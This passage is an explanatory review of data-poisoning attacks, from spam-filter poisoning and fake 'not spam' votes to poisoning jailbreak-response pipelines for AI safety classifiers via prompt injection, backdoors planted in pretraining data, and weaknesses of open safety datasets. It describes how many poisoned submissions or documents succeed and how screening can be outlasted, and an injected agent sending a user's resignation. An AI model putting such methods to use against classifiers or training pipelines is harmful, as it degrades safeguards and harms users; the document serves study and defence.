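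The researchers added the attack emails one at a time and checked how Bogofilter scored 12 genuine messages from four fictional elections. The number of emails needed depended on how much other mail the filter had been trained on. Even when it had been trained on their full collection of ordinary mail and spam, fewer than 50 attack emails were sometimes enough to push an election message over Bogofilter's 99% spam threshold. A focused attack can therefore work without the enormous emails that would make a dictionary attack easy to detect.

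Bogofilter also has an optional setting that makes it train itself on the emails it classifies. With that setting on, it can learn from the attack emails as spam before the user has seen any. Otherwise the attack depends on the user marking them as spam, and Jonker and colleagues assumed that the user always would. They also assumed that voters wouldn't wonder why their passwords hadn't arrived. Voters would be more likely to notice if election officials announced through another channel, such as text messages, that the emails had gone out. Voters could also put the election's address on their allowlist, but they'd have to do it before the filter hid the first message.

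### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI measures whether learning from it would do harm:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training data, and another 50 to use as a test.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
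3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this five times with fresh samples, take the average, and discard the new message if it does too much damage.

The training samples are tiny so that one message, here one of 21, noticeably affects the filter. It would make little difference to a filter trained on 10,000 others.

The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. On average, every attack message made the small filter misjudge at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the test sample, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4 errors. A cutoff between those figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

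The paper describes these experiments as preliminary, and the gap isn't very wide. With no false alarms among 120 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%. That would be tolerable, because the filter would lose only a few of its many examples of spam. A more serious worry is that an attacker could shorten each message until its effect falls below the cutoff, then send more of them.

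RONI failed against focused attacks because its test messages come from mail that has already arrived. A focused attack raises the spam scores of words in one future email. If those words are rare in the older mail, learning them as spam doesn't cause new mistakes in the test. A defender could add examples of the email the attacker wants to block, such as last year's election notice, to the test messages, but would have to guess the target.

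Justin Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 study, shared the paper on the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008 and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Someone choosing training messages by hand might well leave out a 90,000-word email, but would have no reason to leave out an ordinary-looking advertisement that mentions a few company names.

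### Adjustable thresholds

The other defence that Nelson and colleagues tested keeps the poisoned messages in the training data but changes the filter's two score thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher even when the fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer separate the two. The researchers trained a filter on half of the data, used it to score the other half, and chose new thresholds from the results. For each threshold, they counted the spam that scored below it and the legitimate mail that scored above it. They set the lower threshold where spam made up 5% or 10% of that total, and the upper one where it made up 95% or 90%.

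This protected legitimate mail well. The filter never marked any of it as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also labelled almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the data. The user would still have to search through spam for real mail, which is what the spammer wanted.

### False "not spam" votes

In these experiments the attacker couldn't choose the labels. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker who could get the filter to learn messages as legitimate might put spam in the victim's inbox, which would be more useful to a spammer. Their follow-up, *Misleading learners* (2009), demonstrated an attack with that result.

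Anyone with an account on a large webmail service can click "spam" or "not spam", and the service uses the clicks to filter other people's mail. In SpamBayes's formula, a word found in 20 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones scores 0.91, and training the filter on 101 more messages that contain the word and are labeled legitimate would cut its score to 0.17. Webmail services don't publish their formulas, but spammers have the same incentive to get their messages marked "not spam".

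In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) examined four months of users' votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider. Spammers had taken over users' accounts and were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes made the filter mistake spam for legitimate mail, which let the spammers' machines keep sending for longer. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike and found 1.1 million that were probably under a spammer's control.

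Their method had a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that means the share of honest accounts it flagged, a provider with 100 million honest users would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them. Ignoring those users' votes would do little harm, unlike closing their accounts.

False votes are probably most effective where honest ones are scarce, so a million accounts could matter even at a large provider that handles far more mail. Nelson and colleagues observe that people rarely open their spam folder. Few honest users are therefore likely to vote on a message that the filter has already put there, and a modest number of bots could outvote them. Rare words have a similar weakness, because their scores change easily when the filter has little other evidence.

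### Google's account of the Gmail campaigns

According to Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is good evidence that spammers thought the tactic worth trying, since running so many accounts costs money, but it doesn't show that the tactic worked. Bursztein doesn't disclose how many reports or accounts each campaign used, how long it lasted, how Google recognised it, or whether any additional spam reached users. "At least four" counts only the large campaigns that Google noticed, and Google might have missed a successful one.

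Gmail was a harder target than SpamBayes. Bursztein explains that it combined sender-reputation tracking with at least two classifiers and some methods he kept secret, so corrupting one part wouldn't necessarily change the verdict. He also advises designers to limit how much any one user can contribute and to check each new classifier on trusted examples before releasing it.

Outside researchers can't easily test how well a shared filter like Gmail's resists poisoning. Jonker and colleagues, who had attacked a private copy of Bogofilter, considered repeating their experiment on Gmail by opening an account, emailing the poisoned messages to it and marking them as spam. They decided against it because a successful attack might have made Gmail hide real election messages from other people, and they would have had no way to undo it. The published evidence about Gmail's filter therefore comes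 mostly from Google, which has reasons not to reveal the filter's weaknesses.

### Warm-up networks

Since 2018, the most visible attempts to influence Gmail's filter have come from companies that openly advertise "warm-up" services. Email from new senders often lands in the spam folder, and these companies promise to prevent this by exchanging friendly messages across a network of mailboxes. They open the messages, reply to them and, in some networks, mark them as not spam. Many customers are marketers who email strangers, which they call cold email.

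GMass, which sells software for sending such emails, ran a warm-up network of more than 80,000 accounts. Google told the company to close the network or lose its software's connection to Gmail, and GMass shut it down on 31 January 2023. In its announcement, GMass admitted that warm-up systems strain Google's systems "in service of fooling their systems". Growbots, another vendor, switched off its warm-up service for Gmail because Google regarded it as a breach of Google's terms, but kept it running for Outlook and other providers.

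Companies kept selling warm-up services after the ban. Warmup Inbox's *New Gmail Update* promises that all its warm-up messages "will be marked as nonspam" and explains how this could help a sender meet Google's target of no more than 0.1% spam complaints. Suppose a company sends 100 emails on each of five working days and receives one complaint. Its complaint rate is 1 in 500, or 0.2%. If it adds 250 warm-up messages a day, the rate falls to 1 in 1,750, or about 0.06% (Warmup Inbox says 0.08%), although real recipients complain just as often as before. In November 2025, Google's own marketplace still listed another tool, WarmInbox, which offered simulated opens, clicks and replies from a network of inboxes.

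These networks stage activity for a filter to record, as the attacker did with Autograph. It is less certain whether that activity affects the filter's decisions. The dilution works only if Google counts warm-up messages like any others, and the companies that claim it does have something to sell. GMass had less reason to exaggerate once it was closing its network, and it still said that warm-up had made a difference, though it also told customers that warm-up had never been the only thing that mattered.

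Gmail still depends on its users' judgments. Google Cloud's guidelines for bulk senders describe a recipient's decision to mark an email as spam as a "strong signal" about the sender's future mail. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission warned Google that its filters might break the law if they kept Americans from receiving political messages they expected. According to PYMNTS, Google replied that the filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark a particular email as spam. That signal may be objective in the sense that Google doesn't choose it, but users can have political motives for marking an email. A coordinated group could mark a campaign's emails as spam to hide them from its supporters.

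In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024), Google described a new language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. A model that reads reported messages could classify an ordinary newsletter as legitimate even if many users have reported it. Google doesn't say how often the model overrules users, or whether it also checks their "not spam" votes.

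## Jailbreak reports used to retrain an AI safety classifier

A company that discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it, whereas a large email provider soon has thousands of examples of any new kind of spam. A classifier trained on a single example learns little about the next attack of the same kind, so the company can have a language model write many similar jailbreaks and train the classifier on those. In 2026, researchers showed that someone who could only submit jailbreaks could exploit this process to make a classifier refuse 98% of harmless questions about professional law.

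### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the observation that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They suggested that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to stop each new kind quickly. Their process works as follows:

1. A check that is too slow to run during a conversation, such as human review, finds a jailbreak that has already worked.
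2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes variants of it that ask for other kinds of harmful help.
3. The developer retrains the safety classifier on the variants, together with ordinary harmless requests.

The researchers tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the classifier and up to 1,000 variants of each kind. When they retrained it on one example of each kind and no variants, 12% of later attacks succeeded. With 1,000 variants of each kind, about 1.3% did. Some of the later attacks were modified, as an attacker might do after a first failure. The researchers also adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep it refusing harmless requests about as often as before, and these refusals rose only slightly.

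They also tried having a language model write text patterns that block the jailbreaks, like the rules in an ad-blocking list. Patterns written after one example of each kind cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold but did noticeably worse against the modified versions. A retrained classifier handles such changes better.

Peng and colleagues warned that the process might become a target, since attackers who knew how it worked might design attacks around it. They called for more research.

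### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can use this method to update the classifiers that stop its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested it on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack an earlier classifier. After it trained a new classifier on variants of the older half of the prompts, the share of the newer half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

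Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days longer. Retraining also raised false positives on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on a larger number of harmless biology questions would probably correct this.

To learn about new jailbreaks, Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that work on most questions in a dangerous field, hires companies to watch public forums and black markets, and monitors how people use its models. An attacker could try any of these routes by claiming a reward, posting a jailbreak where the hired companies will find it, or using one on Anthropic's models.

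OpenAI retrains a different kind of system, the agent in its web browser, which can read a user's email and act on it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's "rapid response loop" for this agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an AI model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user's. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

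Most of the attacks in this loop come from a language model that OpenAI trained to find them, so outsiders have little influence on what the agent learns. But OpenAI can also add techniques it sees real attackers using. It says it imitates their activity, but doesn't say whether any of their original text ends up in the training data.

### Misleading the model that writes the variants

Rapid Response is exposed to prompt injection because the model that writes the variants has to read text that attackers supply. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a research copy of the process and attacked it this way. Their attacker could submit jailbreaks but couldn't change the labels or the harmless examples.

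Each poisoned submission was a jailbreak that also contained instructions for the variant-writing model. The instructions made that model write harmless questions chosen by the attacker. The process treated everything the model wrote as a jailbreak, so it labelled the questions as harmful and trained the classifier on them.

Checking that a submission is a real jailbreak doesn't stop this attack. When Huang and colleagues used another language model to judge the submissions, it classified 97% of the poisoned ones as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones. As with a spam-trap listing, the evidence is genuine. But the resulting training examples are mislabeled, unlike the clean-label emails that poisoned SpamBayes, and a person reading them would find ordinary questions marked as jailbreaks.

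### Eighteen submissions

The research copy started with 900 jailbreaks, 300 of each of three kinds, and the language model wrote 1,000 variants of each kind. One submission therefore led to an average of 1,000/300, or 3.33, variants. The researchers added 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for a total of 6,000 training examples. To reach a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker needed

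0.01 × 6,000 / 3.33 ≈ 18 submissions.

The process used each submission three or four times, so those 18 produced 54 to 72 examples. The true poisoning rate was somewhat below 1%, because the model that wrote the variants didn't always follow the attacker's instructions.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, writing variants turned each of the attacker's submissions into about three poisoned examples, though they describe this step as an amplifier that turns one submission into hundreds. It multiplied everyone else's submissions by the same factor, so the attacker, who supplied 2% of the jailbreaks (18 of 900), also shaped 2% of the variants (about 60 of 3,000).

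Amplification could matter much more in the situation Rapid Response was designed for. If a developer has seen a new kind of jailbreak only once and asks for 1,000 variants of it, whoever supplied that one example could influence all 1,000. The experiments didn't cover this case.

In the experiments, control over what the variants contained helped the attacker most. When the researchers used embedded instructions to make the classifier block questions about a product, it blocked at least 95% of them. Other methods, such as working the product's name into the jailbreaks, led it to block only 6% to 9.5% of the questions.

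### What the poisoned classifier refused

The main target was Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the classifier Peng and colleagues used. In the first set of experiments, the attacker tried to make it block questions in a particular format, whatever their subject. The poisoned examples came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects. The researchers then tested the classifier on other MMLU questions and on GPQA, which the attacker hadn't used. JSON, HTML and YAML are formats that software uses to store or display information. The last column gives the highest share of questions blocked in any untargeted format.

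| Format targeted | MMLU questions blocked | GPQA questions blocked | Highest share blocked in another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 29.5% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 11.6% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of these questions, before or after retraining. A business whose software sends its requests in JSON could therefore lose nearly all of its service while people typing ordinary questions notice nothing. The attack on multiple-choice questions was less precise and also caused the classifier to block more than a fifth of the questions in some other formats.

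The attacker could also make the classifier block questions about a chosen subject. The researchers picked five subjects at random, and the classifier then blocked 98% of questions in professional law, 96% in econometrics, 75% in international law, 73% in machine learning and 47% in high school biology. The average was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for subjects the attacker hadn't targeted and close to zero without poisoning. The attack on econometrics spread to related subjects such as machine learning, so it would have been easier to notice.

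In the product-name experiments, the attacker tried to block questions that mentioned ChatGPT but not those about its competitors. According to the paper's text, the classifier blocked 98% of questions mentioning ChatGPT and 19% of those mentioning Claude. A chart caption gives 95% for ChatGPT and less than 12% for Claude and Gemini. In further runs that targeted Claude or Gemini with smaller training batches, the classifier blocked 97% to 98% of questions about the target but also 30% to 56% of those about the other products.

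In all these figures, the attack blocks nearly every question about the target, but the figures differ on how much else it blocks, which determines how easily a developer would notice. A language model also wrote the test questions, which were more alike than real users' questions would be. Huang and colleagues think this similarity made it harder for the classifier to tell the products apart, so the attack might be more precise in practice.

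A precise attack would barely change the overall refusal rate. The poisoned classifiers in the further runs blocked less than 1% of ordinary WildChat requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic. If one request in 1,000 mentioned the targeted product and the classifier blocked 98% of those, the overall rate would rise from 0.38% to about 0.48%. A developer who watched only the overall rate might attribute that increase to chance.

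The results for general requests are harder to interpret because the paper reports a larger effect from less poison and doesn't explain why. According to its introduction, poisoning 1% of the data made the classifier block up to 88% of harmless requests. A chart caption gives 39% to 50% at a poisoning rate of 5%, which would take 90 submissions. The lower figures are safer to rely on because they come with four named test collections and a clean baseline of 0.8% to 3.2%. Even at 39%, a developer would quickly notice the refusals. A more selective attack made the classifier block every coding task in a standard test but none of the WildChat requests.

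Huang and colleagues also used poisoned submissions to create a blind spot in the classifier, which then missed up to 96% of the harmful requests in one test.

### Screening the submissions

The researchers tested two defences. In the first, a language model checked each submission for embedded instructions before the variant-writing model read it. This check wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. It did worst on poisoned submissions that targeted coding tasks, missing 24.1% of them.

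If nothing limited the number of attempts, an attacker would need about 175 (18/0.103) at the average rate to get 18 poisoned submissions through. With the coding attack, 75 attempts would be enough. An attacker who learned from each rejection might need fewer.

But those 175 attempts would also produce about 157 rejections. A developer who kept count would see that somebody was attacking the process, and could stop retraining until a person had read the recent submissions. Screening is therefore more useful if the developer treats rejections as a warning instead of just deleting the submissions.

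The false rejections are a smaller problem. Out of 900 clean submissions, the screening model would reject about 34, few enough for a person to check. Dropping them unread would be riskier, because one might be the only example of a new kind of jailbreak.

The researchers also tried removing the embedded instructions and keeping the rest of the submission, but this worked badly. In 35% of the cases where the screening model had correctly found instructions, the cleaning step deleted the whole text, and in 56% it left traces of the instructions.

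### Hardening the variant-writing model

The second defence replaced the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore instructions embedded in the material it reads. When the researchers repeated the attack on professional law, the share of harmless law questions the classifier blocked fell from 98% to 0%.

This is the paper's most encouraging result, but it covers one subject and a fixed set of handwritten instructions that the researchers didn't adapt to the new model. They cite several studies in which attackers who adapted their methods got past SecAlign and similar defences, and they expect that automated methods could mislead any model that writes variants. That prediction is plausible given how often such defences have failed, but the paper doesn't test it.

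A hardened model might also write worse variants. Huang and colleagues raise this concern about specialised paraphrasing models but don't report how well a classifier trained on SecAlign's variants catches real jailbreaks. There is some reason for optimism, because SecAlign is a modified version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Peng and colleagues got their main results with a Llama model of the same size. They also found that switching from the weakest variant-writing model they tried to the strongest reduced successful attacks by only about 40%, far less than writing more variants did.

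Adding more harmless examples to the training data seems less promising. Half of the research copy's training set was already harmless WildChat requests, and the attacker still made the classifier block requests from the same collection. The researchers estimate that the harmless examples would have to outnumber the others many times over, which could slow the response to real jailbreaks.

### Would it work against a real developer?

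Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a deployed classifier. Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as part of Anthropic's production safeguards, but in its own report Anthropic says only that it can use the method, and gives the results of a test. The public version also omits confidential details, so an outsider can't tell what checks a jailbreak goes through before a language model writes variants of it. Before publishing, the researchers told the organisations they thought might be affected and received approval.

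The experiments also made it fairly easy to get a submission accepted, because a language model checked only whether it was harmful and still had its original aim. A developer that collects jailbreaks from real use would mostly see ones that had got past its current classifier, and those can be hard to produce. In Anthropic's public challenge on an earlier classifier, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

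That would deter casual attackers, but it may not make an attack 18 times as much work, because an attacker who found a jailbreak that works on most questions in a field might reuse it for many submissions. A developer could respond by limiting how many examples it accepts of the same technique or from the same person.

The results may also depend on the models used. The researchers used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude refused, and a developer's own model might be easier or harder to mislead. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues reported that a blind-spot attack through the variant-writing model had less effect on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier. They published no overblocking results for Prompt Guard 2, so it's unclear whether overblocking attacks would also be weaker against it.

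### Do speed, generalisation and safety from poisoning conflict?

Huang and colleagues conclude that systems like Rapid Response face a "three-sided security dilemma", in which they can't simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalise well and resist manipulated training data.

This argument has some merit, because a classifier that learns a lot from a few submissions gives each person who submits one a lot of influence. The ability to generalise also helped the attacker, whose exam questions from one collection taught the classifier to refuse questions from another. But the experiments show only that one version of the process lacked protection against poisoning, not that protection is impossible. The SecAlign result suggests that it is possible, since the researchers stopped the attack on law questions by changing one model. In the workshop version, Huang and colleagues wrote that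 this suggests the vulnerability "is not inevitable across all adaptive guard training pipelines", but the later version doesn't include that sentence.

Checking the training data also doesn't have to slow the process down much. If 60 of 3,000 variants are harmless questions with the wrong label, a reviewer who reads 150 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). At 20 seconds each, that takes 50 minutes. Anthropic already spends one to two hours evaluating a new classifier, and sometimes days deploying it. The reviewer might dismiss a single law question as an ordinary error by the model that writes the variants, so finding one should lead to a larger sample. Greater amplification would make the attack easier to spot, because if all 1,000 variants of a new jailbreak were law questions, the first few would reveal it.

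A language model could also check the variants and discard any that look harmless. Huang and colleagues discuss this kind of filtering but report no test of it. They worry that a strict filter would also remove unusual variants, which are often the ones that help a classifier recognise new attacks. The size of this trade-off between generalisation and safety is unknown. The text patterns that Peng and colleagues tried involve a similar trade-off, since a person can inspect them for mistakes but the patterns are less effective against modified attacks.

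Testing the retrained classifier on harmless questions would have exposed most of the overblocking, as long as the test included the kinds of questions affected. In the research copy, the researchers decided when to stop training based on how well the classifier caught jailbreaks, which wouldn't reveal that it had begun to refuse law questions. A general sample like WildChat would reveal the attack on ordinary requests but could miss the one on a product name. Even a test on the right subject can be ambiguous. Anthropic's false positives on biology questions rose by 3.6 percentage points without any known attack, so a developer who saw a similar rise after a poisoned update might mistake it for a normal side effect of retraining.

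## Open training datasets and shared policies for AI safety

Anyone can download WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied Huang and colleagues' harmless requests, and almost anyone could add to it by chatting. Safety researchers train and test classifiers on many public datasets like this one. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, hosts more than 100,000 of all kinds, according to Fendley and colleagues. A planted example in a popular dataset can reach every team that downloads it, much as a bad EasyList rule reaches every ad blocker that uses the list. Unlike a filter rule, the example has no effect until someone trains or tests a model on the dataset.

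### Who adds the examples and who labels them

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two free chatbots, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that people could use without an account if they agreed to have their conversations published. The public version of the dataset contains 1,039,785 conversations, collected from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, and planned to keep the service running and add new conversations.

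Two automatic tools, OpenAI's Moderation service and an open model called Detoxify, often flagged different messages as toxic. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages and Moderation flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool had missed many. If every message flagged by either tool was toxic, Moderation missed 42% of the toxic messages and Detoxify missed 22%. Wrong flags would lower these figures, and toxic messages that both tools missed would raise them.

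*ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of chatbot conversations, used the same two tools and the same Detoxify cutoff. This makes the datasets easy to compare, but if both tools miss some kind of harm, neither dataset's labels will show it.

Some kinds of harm are also rare in WildChat. Moderation classed 88.51% of the toxic user messages as sexual, which leaves roughly 18,000 messages for all other kinds. A few people can supply most of the examples of a particular jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one jailbreak by 211 users, and 274 uses of another by 45. Someone trying to influence what a classifier learns about a rare attack would have few other examples to outweigh, as with the rare words in SpamBayes.

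Crowdsourced datasets, whose contributors write examples on purpose, tend to contain much less harmful material. Open Assistant, for instance, has 46,283 conversations from about 13,500 people, but Moderation flagged only 0.53% of its user messages, so it is a poor source of attacks. Competitions collect attacks by inviting people to break a model, as Anthropic did with its public challenge. The organisers can check whether each attack worked, but the data comes from people who have just shown that they can fool a classifier.

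People can check small datasets more carefully. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which three people had labelled AI responses to several kinds of attack by hand, following a written safety policy. The labellers still sometimes disagreed, and their agreement was 0.786 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Suleymanov and colleagues also report label errors in existing public benchmarks, including ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and an AI model. No method they tested matched ToxicChat's labels more than 77% of the time, whereas several reached 98% on XSTest, which checks whether classifiers refuse safe requests. Wrong labels and difficult cases could each explain part of that gap. A deliberately planted label would be hard to distinguish from an accidental error or a difficult case.

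Other public datasets are one person's work. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* describes one such collection, with 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The author's datasets had more than 500 downloads. Another collection, *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations*, contains 44,376 posts that the language model GPT-5.2 sorted by subject and toxicity.

A model has to read such posts to label them, and some contain instructions meant for AI models. The single-author study found such instructions in 0.5% to 18.85% of the items on four platforms for AI agents. The labels are therefore vulnerable to the kind of attack that Huang and colleagues used on the model that wrote jailbreak variants.

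An attacker with a maintainer's account could also remove examples. Fendley and colleagues point out that almost all research on poisoning language models studies inserted or altered text rather than deletions. Deleting every example of one jailbreak could cause a classifier to miss it, and a reviewer reading the remaining examples would find nothing wrong with them.

### The 250-document result

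*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much planted text an attacker needs. It looks mainly at pretraining, when a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The models trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document started with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The aim was to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish when the phrase appeared.

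The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
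| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share is more than 40 times smaller at the bottom of the table than at the top, yet the attack worked in every row. A limit stated as a percentage therefore gives a false sense of security. If a developer learned from the smallest training run that 0.007% is dangerous and set a limit ten times stricter, at 0.0007%, a training set of 260 billion tokens could still contain 1.82 million poisoned tokens. That is about 1,080 documents, more than four times the 250 an attacker needs.

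Adding clean text probably does so little because the trigger phrase rarely appears in it. Similarly, doubling both the spam and the legitimate mail that SpamBayes learns from does not change the score of the word "tender" if none of the new messages contains it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

The result is compatible with Kearns and Li's much higher bound, which concerns errors across all inputs. A backdoor changes the model's response only to inputs that contain the trigger, so the model's overall error rate barely changes.

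Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

### From gibberish to safety classifiers

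Producing gibberish is a fairly simple behaviour to implant, and it does little for an attacker beyond disrupting the model. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier research had found harder to implant. The pretraining experiments also left out the later training that companies normally do before releasing a model. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

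In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set so that the finished model would issue a harmful computer command in response to a trigger. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. It did about as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tasks.

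The 0.1% share in this attack was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the gibberish attack's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack became much weaker, though it still sometimes worked. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour they want and on the training that follows.

Unlike the two studies above, *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning on a safety classifier. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to create a blind spot, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. However, the paper assumes an insider who can edit the training data.

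An outsider who contributes to WildChat is in a weaker position, because they can choose what to type but not how the tools label it, and most developers probably use only part of the dataset. If the outsider plants 250 conversations, or 0.024% of the total, a developer who draws 3,000 conversations at random will on average pick up fewer than one planted conversation. Random sampling helps because it reduces the number of poisoned examples, whereas adding clean data reduces only their share.

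Selecting examples by subject gives less protection. Bowers and colleagues set their classifier's threshold using about 5,000 harmless biology-related queries from WildChat and other sources. Filtering by subject discards most of WildChat but keeps any planted query about biology. The researchers allowed the classifier to flag 1% of the queries, or about 50, so a few dozen harmful queries in the set could have made the classifier noticeably more lenient. They also filtered the queries for harmfulness, so a planted query would have had to get past that check.

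### When clean data make the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made an attack work.

Researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The model produced 5,000 lists, none of which contained any German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

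Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so training could link German to either one, and it tends to favour the task. The clean lists show the same task without any influence from German, so training links German to the name instead.

A model that writes unrelated numbers can pass on a habit to a model trained on them only if the two started out the same. But clean data can strengthen other kinds of poison. In one test, researchers trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of digits that had a white patch and the wrong label. The classifier then gave that wrong label to 9.8% of other digits with the patch. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

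Someone reviewing the poisoned lists would see only numbers. A team that tested the lists by training a model on them alone would see the model behave normally, and might then combine them with a larger dataset of the same kind. A higher percentage of poisoned lists also does not always produce a stronger effect. In one series of tests with 30,000 lists, the model answered in German most often when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never did so when all of them were.

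The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it works best when the clean examples closely resemble them. Adding unrelated clean data weakened it.

### Changes between review and download

Even a careful review covers only the data the reviewer saw. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described split-view and frontrunning attacks, which could exploit this limit. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites their work as evidence that both attacks are practical at low cost.

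A split-view attack exploits datasets that consist of web addresses. LAION, a large image dataset, lists the addresses of pictures, which each team downloads itself. If one of the listed domains expires, as SpamCannibal's did, an attacker can register it and serve different pictures from the ones the dataset's makers saw.

A frontrunning attack exploits the timing of a snapshot. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its articles, and many developers train on those instead of the live pages. An attacker who knows the schedule can edit an article just before Wikipedia copies it. Another editor may undo the change within minutes, but the snapshot still contains it.

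Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. In a 260-billion-token training set, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens, over 1,600 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents. The estimate dates from 2023, and dataset makers may have fixed some of the weaknesses since. A checksum, which shows whether a file has changed, would reveal a swapped picture but not a bad edit that was already in the snapshot.

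Anthropic argues that getting material into a training set has always been a bigger obstacle for attackers than producing enough of it. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned web page could just make the page longer. Open safety datasets make it easier to get material included. WildChat told users that it would publish their conversations, so contributors knew where their text would end up, though not who would train on it.

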